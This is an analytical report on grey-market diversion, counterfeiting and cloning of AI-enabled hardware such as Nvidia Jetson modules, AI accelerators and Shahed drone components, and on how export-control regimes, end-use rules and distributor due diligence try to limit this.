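# Grey-market copying of AI-enabled hardware and the limits of capability control

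## What grey-market replication is and which rules apply to it

Governments restrict exports of AI chips, guided drones and other hardware that has both civilian and military uses. Most of these restrictions apply to physical goods. A company needs a licence to ship certain products to certain countries, and the government can refuse to grant one. Grey-market replication lets a buyer get the controlled capability anyway, through copies, counterfeits, rebuilt goods or assembly from parts diverted from lawful trade. Smuggling finished products weakens the same controls.

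In August 2026 Ukraine's defence intelligence service announced that it had found an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and other autonomous machines, in a new Russian missile, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). Nvidia had closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales there in 2022. The model in the missile, the Jetson Orin NX 16GB, came out a year later, as OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* notes, so it must have reached Russia some other way. Nvidia said that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels". New ones are not hard to order either. In March 2026 Arrow, a large distributor, listed the module at $699, or $599 each for a thousand, on its product page *NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX 16GB*. The module is a legal product, and every sale except the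 last may have been lawful.

### The terms

Several different things can happen to a product like the Jetson, and they break different laws.

Diversion is the movement of a lawfully made product to a user or use that the rules forbid. The original maker usually sells the product legally, and the export offence occurs later, when somebody sends it on to the forbidden destination.

The grey market is trade in genuine goods outside the channels their maker authorised. A reseller who ignores a distribution contract may not have broken any statute, and whether they have can depend on the country. Shipping export-controlled chips to China without the required licence violates US law, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a research group's estimate of AI chip smuggling, points out that selling them inside China is not illegal.

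A counterfeit is a part or device sold under a false brand, grade or origin, which someone other than the named maker produced or relabelled. The offence is fraud or trademark infringement, and export law may not apply. Investigators find counterfeits in weapons. Hayes (2025), in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, worked with Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, and CAR confirmed with brand owners that some of the parts it had recovered were fakes. An American logo on a chip in missile debris therefore does not prove that an American company made the chip.

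A clone is a working copy of another maker's design, built with or without permission. Russia builds Iran's Shahed 136 attack drone under the name Geran-2, and leaked emails from 2023 describe agreements between an Iranian firm and the Russian plant for components and metals. Permission settles the question of intellectual property, but it does not make the transfer lawful under arms-control rules. When Iran first supplied Shaheds for the war in Ukraine in 2022, a UN Security Council resolution still restricted the transfer of drones with that range. Customs officers may also have no finished drones to intercept, because a copier with the drawings and a factory can build them domestically.

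A kit is a set of parts that the buyer finishes, and gun kits are the clearest example. *Category 0—Nuclear Materials, Facilities, and Equipment*, part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's US export rules, identifies a gun's frame or receiver as the part that customarily carries the serial number when the law requires one. A person who completes an unmarked frame at home has made a privately made firearm, or ghost gun, with no serial number, though a 2022 federal rule treats some kits as firearms. Drones raise a similar problem. Hayes describes Ukrainian strikes on Russian infrastructure with "little more than weaponised, long-range model aircraft". Often the explosive is the only military part and the user adds it at or just before launch, so the people who sold the airframe and electronics sold civilian goods.

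### The export regimes

International regimes set common lists and standards for this hardware, but these are not legally binding. National governments then write the licence requirements, and exporters who ignore them can go to prison.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) dates from 1987 and has 35 member states, called partners, but no inspectors. It classifies rockets and drones by range and payload. According to the MTCR's official account, Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and their major subsystems. Partners are to apply a strong presumption of denial to these exports, and they may never export the factories that make them. Category II covers other complete systems with a range of at least 300 km, whatever their payload, and a long list of less sensitive components. Governments decide Category II licences case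 by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that a drone that cannot fly 300 km falls outside both categories. Since 2003, partners have also had to keep "catch-all" controls over unlisted goods that may be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

The complete Shahed drone, with a reported maximum range of 2,000 km, is well inside MTCR Category II. But Hayes reports a preliminary analysis in which very few components of recovered Shaheds met the MTCR threshold. Meanwhile, the United States has loosened its reading of Category I, the top category. A 2020 policy moved some large drones slower than 800 km per hour to Category II treatment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone exports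 much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an unnamed official who said the aim was to stop ceding the market to Turkey and China.

The Wassenaar Arrangement does a similar job for conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). It replaced COCOM, the Western bloc's Cold War export-control body, and began work in 1996. Its 42 member states maintain one control list for munitions and another for dual-use goods such as electronics, computers, sensors and navigation equipment. Each state decides alone whether to grant a licence (Wassenaar Arrangement, *About Us*). Changes to the lists need consensus among the members, which include Russia but not China.

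The Wassenaar Arrangement's need for consensus has become a serious obstacle to updating its control lists. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted the blocked controls themselves. The EU's September 2025 update added advanced computing chips, quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The Arrangement still revised its entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, among others, in December 2025, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), but the rules that matter for AI chips are now national.

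The main rules are the US Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a Commerce Control List on which every entry has a classification number. To determine whether a listed product needs a licence, an exporter finds its number, notes the reason for control, and looks up the destination on a separate country chart. Items that fall under the regulations but match no entry on the list are labelled EAR99, a residual class defined in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*. EAR99 goods, which include a great deal of ordinary electronics, need no licence unless they are destined for an embargoed country, a buyer of concern or a prohibited use.

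The Jetson is one step up from that. Nvidia's *Jetson FAQ* gives its class as 5A992.c, an entry for mass-market products with encryption. The same page lists China and Hong Kong among the regions where Nvidia offers the Orin NX 16GB, but not Russia. A trader in Hong Kong could therefore buy the module openly, but shipping it on to Russia would be forbidden.

AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that train and run large AI models, have had much stricter treatment since October 2022. In that month BIS created new list entries for advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them, and put end-use controls on the same goods and on supercomputers, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. Its stated purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. The 2022 rule applied to chips that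 combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. The newer rule scores a chip by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on:

score = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Chips that score 4,800 or more are controlled, and a second test covers smaller chips with high performance per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the rule, scores just under 2,400. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, but it lifted the restriction that July. Epoch AI notes that China then restricted imports of the chip.

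End-use controls require a licence because of how a product will be used, even if it is on no control list. In the EU, Article 4.1 of the dual-use regulation applies when goods may serve chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, when they have a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or when they will become parts for military items that left the EU without authorisation. The American version is broader. Section 744.3 of the US regulations covers EAR99 goods as well as listed ones, and applies to exports to 22 countries for uses that include certain drones. The weakness everywhere is that the controls depend on what the exporter knows. In Britain, Hayes explains, a licence is required only when the exporter is aware of the prohibited use or the government has "informed" the exporter of it. A distributor selling a few hundred voltage regulators to another distributor rarely knows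 how they will be used, and has little commercial reason to find out.

The Common High Priority List exists to give such sellers a reason. It sets out 50 customs tariff lines covering goods that the G7 and the EU regard as likely to be diverted to Russian weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) sorts them into four tiers, with integrated circuits at the top and machine tools at the bottom. The lines are broad. One covers all processors and controllers, another covers ball bearings, and together the 50 include both EAR99 parts and accelerators under the 2022 chip controls. They also include the Jetson Orin NX, which Arrow lists under tariff code 8471.50, in Tier 3.A.

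The priority list is meant to make exporters look harder at the buyer. Existing control or sanctions lists already cover its categories, and shipping something on it is not in itself an offence. British end-use controls, by contrast, cover only goods that are on no control list, but breaching them is a crime. Hayes thinks that British authorities are blurring this difference by asking exporters to prove their diligence under threat of prosecution, which he calls a "back-door route to enforcement". A more basic limit is that factories outside the countries that apply the priority list make many or even most of its simpler items. China is not in the Global Export Control Coalition, the 39 countries that coordinate export controls against Russia.

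China has its own export controls. From 18 November 2026, exporters there need a licence for autopilots and engines specially designed for unmanned aircraft, some complete drones and some drone technology, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Not every part that works in a drone is "specially designed" for one, so a general-purpose computer or camera would not obviously qualify.

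### Four classes of hardware

The effect of these rules varies widely between goods. The table sorts the hardware into four classes by an item's price, how many firms make it, and how well anyone can track it after the first sale.

| Class | Price | Makers | Traceability | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators, such as the Nvidia H100 | About $25,000 for an H100; roughly 1.5 to 2 times that on resale | Few, with Nvidia dominant | Fairly good for large orders; Nvidia inspects some sites | US chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 |
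| Embedded AI modules, such as the Jetson Orin NX | $599 to $699; the Orin range lists from $199 to $2,149 | Nvidia and a modest number of rivals | Weak after the first distributor; used units circulate freely | Low US class (5A992.c), end-use controls, priority list |
| Commodity parts, such as voltage regulators | Low, often a few dollars or less | About 300 in CAR's wreckage sample alone | Poor; usually no serial number | Often EAR99, with end-use controls and the priority list |
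| Kits, for guns or small drones | Typically hundreds of dollars for a gun kit | Many, including small firms | None for an unmarked gun frame | Firearms law for guns; the MTCR only for drones that reach 300 km |

The accelerator is the easiest of the four to control. Few firms make it, it costs as much as a car, and it is of little use except in quantity, so buyers place orders large enough to attract attention. Epoch AI describes one $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. But Epoch AI also counts that order among its reported smuggling cases. The chips apparently got through despite the inspection, which suggests that traceability alone may not prevent smuggling.

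An embedded AI module is a small computer that runs AI inside a machine without a network link. At the bulk price, about 40 Jetson Orin NX modules cost as much as one H100. Nvidia sells the modules through distributors and online retailers, and partner companies build them into finished computers, so a module can change hands several times and end up inside another product before anyone uses it. Every Jetson module still comes from one company, Nvidia, which could in principle question its distributors.

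Commodity parts are mass-produced components with many civilian uses. The manufacturers in CAR's sample are headquartered in at least 24 countries or territories, and the brand on a chip may belong to a firm that only designed it and hired a factory elsewhere to make it. In January 2025 CAR asked a European manufacturer about a signal relay from a North Korean missile. The company replied that it mass-produced the part without serial numbers for a wide range of civil industries, sold it through multiple distributors, and could not see or control later sales, including those online. It is hard to see what a conventional licence requirement would add in such a case, because the manufacturer could not tell the government where its parts end up.

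Kits are hard to cover with any list of controlled products, because the product does not exist until the buyer assembles it. Lawmakers have to decide how complete a set of parts must be before they treat it as the finished product. US export rules, for example, give a firearm parts kit the same classification as its most restricted component. This approach requires at least one restricted component, which a small drone built from hobby parts may not have.

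### What counts as success

Almost no control keeps every unit from every forbidden buyer, but a control can still partly succeed by leaving those buyers with fewer units, a higher price, a longer wait or a worse product. A control can do well on some of these measures and badly on others, and each has to be compared with a baseline.

For the number of units, the baseline is what the buyer would have bought without controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100) were smuggled by the end of 2025. That figure alone does not show how well the controls worked, because Chinese companies might have ordered several times as many in an open market.

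One batch of about 2,000 chips in Epoch AI's data cost roughly $50 million from the manufacturer and resold for $103 million. Whether such a mark-up matters depends on the hardware. Doubling the price of 10,000 H100s adds $250 million, a significant expense even for a large company, while doubling the price of 1,000 Jetson modules adds about $600,000, a minor expense for a missile programme.

Export controls are not necessarily the cause of a delay in getting parts, because lawful buyers wait too. When Arrow listed the Jetson Orin NX in March 2026, it had none in stock and quoted a manufacturer's lead time of 24 weeks. Weapon builders sometimes wait less than that for simpler parts. Ukrainian forces recovered a Shahed on 22 April 2023 containing a power converter that, according to CAR, a company in China had made that January. This is only one component in one drone, but controls cannot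 have delayed the builders much in that case.

Simple counts don't measure loss of quality. Buyers pushed onto the grey market may get counterfeits, used units or no warranty, while those who stay within the law may get a product that is weaker by design, such as the H20. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the 2025 ban. Epoch AI estimates their combined computing capacity as equal to that of around 220,000 H100s. At $25,000 each, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s.

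People who study these controls disagree about which of these effects are achievable, and for which goods. Some argue that hardware on general sale cannot be contained at all, because too many firms make it and too many traders resell it. Others, including Hayes, would put less effort into lengthening product lists and more into end use and the distributors that handle most diverted parts. Another proposal, which applies mainly to accelerators, is to build location verification into the chip so that the exporter or the government can check that it is still where its licence allows.

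## The view that widely sold hardware cannot be contained

The most pessimistic of these views is that governments cannot contain hardware that shops and distributors sell worldwide. The people who hold it mostly have small drones in mind. Hayes, an export-control specialist, writes that some items are "so ubiquitous as to suggest that export controls would be impractical", and gives small hobby and commercial drones and their components as the main example. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), reports that more than 65 armed groups possess drones. It describes control over their purchases as almost impossible, because the groups can order civilian models from general platforms such as Amazon.

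Delina Goxho gives the broadest version in *No Monopoly Left*, a policy brief for the Egmont Institute (2026). After September 2001, she writes, Western states regarded armed drones such as the Predator as their own. Cheap drones have since turned that advantage into what she calls "a shared grammar of violence". Islamic State dropped grenades from consumer quadcopters in Iraq and Syria, and its West African branch, according to a UN report that Goxho cites, now imports spare parts commercially and reassembles drones locally. Goxho thinks that much of what spreads is know-how, and customs officers cannot inspect that at a border. Ukrainian specialists, for example, have trained Malian rebels to use drones steered through an optical fibre, which are almost immune to jamming.

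The US government has accepted part of this reasoning. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in the preamble to one of its 2026 drone rules that capabilities which once gave a military advantage now reach consumers at much lower cost, and that "relevant export controls have not kept pace". In August BIS raised the flight time at which national-security controls begin to three hours and dropped wind-gust tolerance as a criterion, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS eases export controls on certain unmanned aerial vehicles* (2026). The same rule moved propellers, cables and chargers for military drones into a less restricted category. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* gives foreign availability as one reason, meaning that buyers could already get some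 of these once-sensitive items anywhere. But BIS also wanted to help American drone makers sell abroad, and it kept its controls on military and missile-related drones, so the rule is only modest evidence that containment has failed.

### From civilian parts to a weapon

The argument starts with the large civilian markets for motors, batteries, cameras, radio links and small processors, where most buyers have nothing to do with weapons. A licence requirement broad enough to cover a weapon builder's order would also cover all the other orders.

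A buyer refused in one country can also try another. Many manufacturers, especially in China, are outside the Global Export Control Coalition, so a refusal may only move the sale. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls attempts to stop the spread of AI "brittle" because they depend on a single chokepoint. The coalition may have no chokepoint for simple drone parts.

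The Shahed 136 drone has a reported range of 2,000 km, more than six times the MTCR's 300 km line, so a government that received an application to export one would have clear grounds to examine it. But a builder with a factory imports processors, navigation modules and voltage regulators rather than the finished drone. In the preliminary analysis that Hayes reports, very few of the components in documented Shaheds met the regime's threshold.

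The gap arises because range is a property of the whole aircraft, not of a component such as a voltage regulator. The designer gets 2,000 km from the airframe, engine and fuel together, and can use quite ordinary electronics. Governments could lower the thresholds for components, but a control-list entry that covered the Shahed's regulators would probably cover many civilian ones as well. Hayes concludes that builders can now make one-way attack drones with many characteristics of a long-range cruise missile while staying partly or even wholly outside the multilateral regimes.

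Much older rules have the same gap. Britain has restricted aircraft parts for Iran since the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. The restriction covers engines, propellers and avionics, including those for drones, but not general-purpose electronics. Engines look like a better target for controls because fewer firms make them, and Germany restricts exports of certain drone engines to certain states. Such controls may come too late for the Shahed, since investigators have found Iranian-made engines in the wreckage.

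The last step concerns the explosive, which is often the only military part. EU law treats an aircraft as military if someone has "specially designed or modified" it for military use. Many drones do not meet that test until a user arms them, so an exporter can truthfully describe the shipment as civilian. DIIS raises the possibility of controlling key weapons-related components instead, but expects armed groups to improvise around such controls. Goxho describes such a case in Burkina Faso, where fighters from al-Qaeda's regional affiliate attacked army positions in February 2025 with small drones and improvised explosives.

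### Why falling costs weaken a fixed threshold

Even a well-chosen threshold may not stay useful for long, because a given level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmark tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. On one of the tests, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science called GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% for about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004.

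The rate at which costs fall is uncertain and uneven. Roodman and Bye find that they fall about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

Training costs fall too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two causes with a simple model:

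performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into the performance of the trained model. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Over time, more people can therefore afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Everyone also gets more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

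The US chip rule limits chip speed, and the limit stays the same as algorithms improve. Suppose a training job takes one H100 a month. The H20, which falls below the rule's threshold of 4,800, has between a sixth and a seventh of the H100's score. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that pace, an H20 could do the same job in a month about two years later, without anyone breaking or changing the rule. This calculation ignores memory, and language models may not follow the image-recognition trend, but any steady improvement in algorithms eventually has the same effect.

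How much this matters depends on what the control is for. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes frontier targets, which limit who can build the most advanced systems at any given time, from fixed-capability targets, which keep one particular ability away from people. The most advanced systems need ever larger clusters of chips, while any particular ability gets cheaper every year. Toner thinks export controls are "useless" for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

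Toner was writing about terrorists' use of AI models, but recognising a truck from the air is also a fixed capability, which does not get harder to achieve when a laboratory releases a better model. Pilz and colleagues add that many applications have a performance ceiling, and that smaller actors catch up as the leaders approach it. If a drone already recognises trucks reliably, keeping its builder one chip generation behind may make little difference. But the other side can make the task harder with decoys or camouflage, and the builder may then need a better model and a faster chip.

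Enforcement also gets more expensive. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, treats each actor as comparing the value of a capability with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, and the authorities have more people to watch. Controls can therefore weaken even when the policy stays the same. Sytsma still thinks that export controls give governments a limited time to prepare defences.

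The 13-fold figure is only a rough guide to what will run on a drone. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks "an imperfect proxy" for what AI costs in the market, and none of their five tests measures vision or flight. A drone has to interpret camera images many times a second, often without a network link, on a light, low-power computer. Part of the fall in price may also reflect lower profit margins rather than greater efficiency, and lower margins do not make a model any smaller. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors arrive.

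Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, but a desktop graphics card can draw hundreds of watts, far more than an embedded module. Price is probably not the main constraint on drones. Goxho puts the cost of building a Shahed at roughly $50,000, so a Jetson Orin NX at $699 would add about 1.4%. More efficient models matter because they let a builder do more with a module that is already on sale.

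### One drone or ten thousand

All this is good evidence that a determined buyer can get a drone, but weaker evidence that the same buyer can get tens of thousands at a consistent quality and price.

Goxho expects Ukrainian factories to produce seven million drones in 2026. She reports that deliveries to the armed forces have reached 200,000 a month, ten times the rate of a year earlier. At that rate, deliveries would total 2.4 million a year, so the seven million depends on further growth. But the coalition's controls are aimed at Russia, and Ukraine builds its drones with its allies' support, so its output is weak evidence of what a buyer under sanctions could build.

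Russia is the harder case for supporters of controls. In its part of the report with Hayes, CAR cites an estimate that Russia's Alabuga plant made at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones between January and August 2024, or nearly 600 a month. Sanctions did not prevent production in the thousands, but that production required a state, a factory and agreements with an Iranian supplier. Although CAR says that production on this scale requires reliable procurement networks, an armed group that wants ten quadcopters can get them without such a network.

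Quality also matters more in bulk. CAR documented nearly 2,000 components in 20 Shaheds, or about 100 per drone. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone has 100 parts, that it fails if any one of them fails, and that each part is faulty with probability p:

share of drones that work = (1 − p)^100

If one part in a thousand is faulty, about 90% of the drones work. If one in a hundred is faulty, only about 37% work. A factory that buys from unknown resellers must therefore test its parts or accept losses, whereas a hobbyist can replace a failed part. Losses may be tolerable for a weapon meant to be used once. Goxho says of Iran's drone campaign in the Gulf that "volume was always the strategy". A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, 80 times as much as the Shahed it destroys.

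Goxho's African cases fit the ubiquity argument less well than her title suggests, because most of the drones came from governments that chose to supply them. Sudan's army received Iranian Mohajer-6 drones on cargo flights and Turkish Bayraktar TB2s through Egypt, while the United Arab Emirates allegedly equipped its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces. Ethiopia bought Turkish, Iranian and Chinese drones for the Tigray war, and the governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all acquired TB2s. These are large military aircraft, and the supplying governments could have refused. Goxho blames competition for influence and profit, and Turkey attaches no human rights conditions to its sales. This is a failure of political will, and it would be a problem even if drones were not sold to consumers. Goxho herself writes that drones are now available to anyone "willing to find a supplier and pay the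 price".

Suppliers are also more concentrated than the word "ubiquitous" implies. The day BIS eased its export rules in August 2026, the White House imposed tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones and components. According to DLA Piper (2026), it cited the security risk of relying too heavily on foreign manufacturers, particularly Chinese ones. That dependence would hardly be a security risk if drones and parts were equally easy to get in bulk everywhere. There may therefore be a chokepoint for bulk supply, but China controls it and may disagree with the coalition about whom to supply.

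Hayes makes an exception for some hardware. On the limited evidence of CAR's sample, he judges the MTCR "largely functional in controlling a small subset of items".

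## The view that controls should target distributors and end use

Control lists work less well for common electronics, where Hayes and the weapons investigators at CAR would pay more attention to middlemen. Manufacturers sell many small parts through distributors, which supply other distributors, wholesalers and online retailers. CAR's investigations suggest that diversion usually begins in that trade, after a lawful first sale.

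### How investigators trace a part

CAR has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. Its field teams photograph recovered weapons and their components where they find them, record the markings, and enter these in a database called iTrace. A marking may show the brand, model and date of manufacture. CAR then sends the manufacturer a trace request to find out who bought the part. If the buyer was a distributor, CAR asks the distributor who bought it next, and continues down the chain until a company has no record or does not cooperate.

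A single trace may end early, but CAR can combine it with others. In 2023 its investigators found a Japanese-made component in the wreckage of a Shahed drone in Ukraine. UN experts had already seen the same model of component in drones that attacked Saudi Arabia in 2019. With the manufacturer's help, CAR established that both components came from one production batch, which had gone to a Hong Kong company in 2017, so one buyer had apparently supplied parts for drones in two wars. The stated end user was a Chinese electronics firm.

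Between February 2022 and April 2025, CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 trace requests about parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean missiles and drones. Many of these investigations led to the same handful of large distributors, even though they covered hundreds of supply chains and many manufacturers. A regulator could supervise these distributors much more easily than the roughly 300 manufacturers in CAR's sample.

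Large distributors handle much of the ordinary trade in electronics, so many traces would lead to them even if they checked their customers as well as anyone else. The traces therefore don't show that these distributors are unusually careless. CAR's report with Hayes doesn't name them or give the share of traces that reached each one, and CAR can examine only part of the wreckage. But the convergence of traces on a few companies is good evidence that those companies could see much of the diverted trade if they looked for it.

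Further down the chain, the number of companies grows again. Kyiv Post's *EU-Made Parts Found in Killer Russian Drones Despite Sanctions* describes an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. Trade data for January 2024 to March 2025 showed 672 shipments to Russia of sanctioned components from European manufacturers. The shipments came from 178 companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong, which averaged fewer than four each. Authorities that go after the last seller before Russia therefore face many small companies, which are harder to find than the large distributors further up the chain and have less to lose.

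CAR also found that most intermediaries have no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities. They are local distributors and online retailers who want to make a profit, which suggests that many would respond to a higher risk of punishment.

### From a European manufacturer to a North Korean missile

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) first documented a North Korean ballistic missile in Ukraine in January 2024, after a strike on Kharkiv. Later that year it examined the navigation systems of three more, one in March and two in September, and identified two components from a single EU manufacturer. CAR traced the components with the manufacturer's help but does not name the companies.

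The manufacturer made one component in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and shipped each the following month to the same distributor in Hong Kong. Both exports were legal. CAR identified three wholesalers in China as the reported customers for the component from the March missile. A Hong Kong logistics company also appears in the chain.

Wholesaler A had taken part in trade shows on the Chinese–North Korean border since at least 2009. Kim Jong-il, then North Korea's leader, had reportedly visited the company in the mid-2000s. Wholesaler B was a customer for the components from both the March and September missiles. CAR could not identify any holder between the wholesalers and the February 11 Factory in North Korea, which assembled the missiles. It also could not show which wholesaler passed the parts on, or how the parts crossed the border.

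UN sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes date from 2006, so the law already forbade the final transfer. The European company could still truthfully say that it had sold an ordinary part to a distributor in Hong Kong. But Wholesaler A's history was not secret, and anyone who asked the distributor who its customers were and looked them up would have had reason to worry. An exporter has little reason to ask if the rule punishes only knowing violations.

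However, these parts left Europe about three and six years before CAR found them, so a new control may do nothing about components already in a warehouse.

### Hayes's proposal and the existing rules

When CAR traces a part, the manufacturer or its government often replies that no export control applied at the time of sale. Hayes would fill this gap with a new end-use control on both listed and unlisted goods. An exporter would need a licence if it knew of a forbidden use, had been warned of one by the government, or had reason to suspect that one could occur. The control would start with goods for drones, and governments could later extend it to other products. They could apply it to all destinations or only to some. It would supplement existing end-use controls by letting governments require a licence for reasons beyond weapons of mass destruction or military use in an embargoed country.

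For Britain, the main additions would be listed goods and the exporter's own suspicion as a trigger. Hayes's version would also give enforcement a clearer basis. For the most relevant offences under Britain's Russia sanctions, an exporter can currently answer a demand for proof of diligence by saying that there were no reasonable grounds for suspicion.

EU law differs between member states on this point, because each state may extend the basic end-use control to exporters who have "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), 15 of the 27 states have done so, and Belgium has in part. The 11 that have not include Germany, France and the Netherlands. If the manufacturer in the North Korean case was German, suspicion alone would not have obliged it to apply for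 a licence, though it might have in Sweden.

CAR also complains that the EU control depends too much on where the end user is and deals poorly with buyers who change the stated use after the sale. Hayes points to a legal obstacle in the EU's definition of arms embargoes, which leaves out the one on China because that embargo predates the EU in its present form. Britain is now free to depart from this definition, so he thinks it could adopt his control more easily.

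The nearest existing rule is an American one that already covers unlisted goods. eCFR's *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems* requires a licence if the seller knows that someone will use the item to make, operate or repair a drone or rocket with a range of at least 300 km in one of the 22 countries. The seller also needs a licence if it knows that the item is for a drone in one of those countries but cannot determine the drone's range. BIS may warn a company about a particular sale or customer, but companies must comply even without a warning. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS must refuse the licence if it finds that the export would make a material contribution to such weapons.

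Section 744.3 also applies to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country. A Hong Kong distributor that sells an American chip to a Chinese wholesaler therefore has, in principle, the same duty as the company that shipped the chip from the United States. But American officials can enforce that duty only if they find out about the sale and can punish the seller.

The American rule is narrower than Hayes's proposal because it requires knowledge, although US regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. It also covers a narrower range of products and uses. A small quadcopter with a range of 10 km falls outside the rule unless someone intends to use it to deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

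### What governments adopted in 2025 and 2026

The EU acted two months before Hayes published his proposal. Its eighteenth package of Russia sanctions, in July 2025, introduced what Baker McKenzie's *EU adopts 18th EU sanctions package against Russia* calls a "catch-all provision" for advanced technology. The provision covers the goods in Annex VII of the sanctions regulation, a broad list that includes integrated circuits. An exporter needs authorisation to send these goods to any third country once the national authority has warned that they may end up in Russia. In the preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the EU presents the measure as a tool for investigating suspected evasion, not as a new general restriction. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risk, notes that authorities can now step in even when a transaction looks compliant on paper.

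Britain followed with Sanctions End-Use Controls, which took effect on 13 May 2026. Until then, officials who suspected that a shipment would be diverted could advise the exporter, who was free to send it anyway. They can now issue a written notice, after which exporting without a licence is a crime. The UK government's *Sanctions End-Use Controls* (2026) gives the example of a company selling industrial cooling systems to a distributor in Central Asia. Customs officers stop the shipment at the port, the government refuses a licence because it expects the distributor to re-export the goods to Russia, and the company stops dealing with that distributor.

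The British control covers sanctioned goods under many sanctions regimes, though Skadden's *UK Introduces Sanctions End-Use Controls* (2026) identifies evasion of the Russia sanctions as the main reason for it. Like the EU provision, it takes effect only once an official notices a shipment. Exporters with their own suspicions cannot apply for a licence in advance. Under the guidance, they should investigate further and consider dropping the sale, since older rules already forbid supplying Russia indirectly.

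| Rule | Goods covered | What triggers the licence requirement | Forbidden use or destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes's proposal | Listed and unlisted | Knowledge, a government warning or reason to suspect | Drone-related uses at first |
| UK end-use controls | Unlisted | Knowledge or a warning | Weapons of mass destruction; military use under an arms embargo |
| UK Sanctions End-Use Controls, 2026 | Sanctioned goods outside the strategic controls | A warning | Diversion to a sanctioned country or person |
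| EU dual-use regulation, Article 4 | Unlisted | Knowledge or a warning; suspicion in 15 states | Much as in the older UK controls |
| EU Russia catch-all, 2025 | Annex VII technology | A warning | Russia |
| US section 744.3 | Listed and unlisted | Knowledge or a warning | Mainly drones and rockets with a range of 300 km or more, in 22 countries |

None of the new rules contains Hayes's third trigger, the exporter's own reason to suspect. The EU has come closer to it through a separate duty on sellers. Companies that sell Common High Priority List goods outside the EU and its partner countries must assess the risk that the goods will reach Russia and adopt procedures to reduce it. The European Commission's *Enhanced Due Diligence for Operators Manufacturing and/or Trading with CHP Items* (2025) explains that they must also ensure, where they can, that foreign companies they control do the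 same. In February 2025 the EU extended the duty to certain generating sets and switches, after investigators found such items in Iranian and Chinese drones that Russia uses. If a part later turns up in Russia, the authorities may treat the exporter's poor checks as a sanctions violation.

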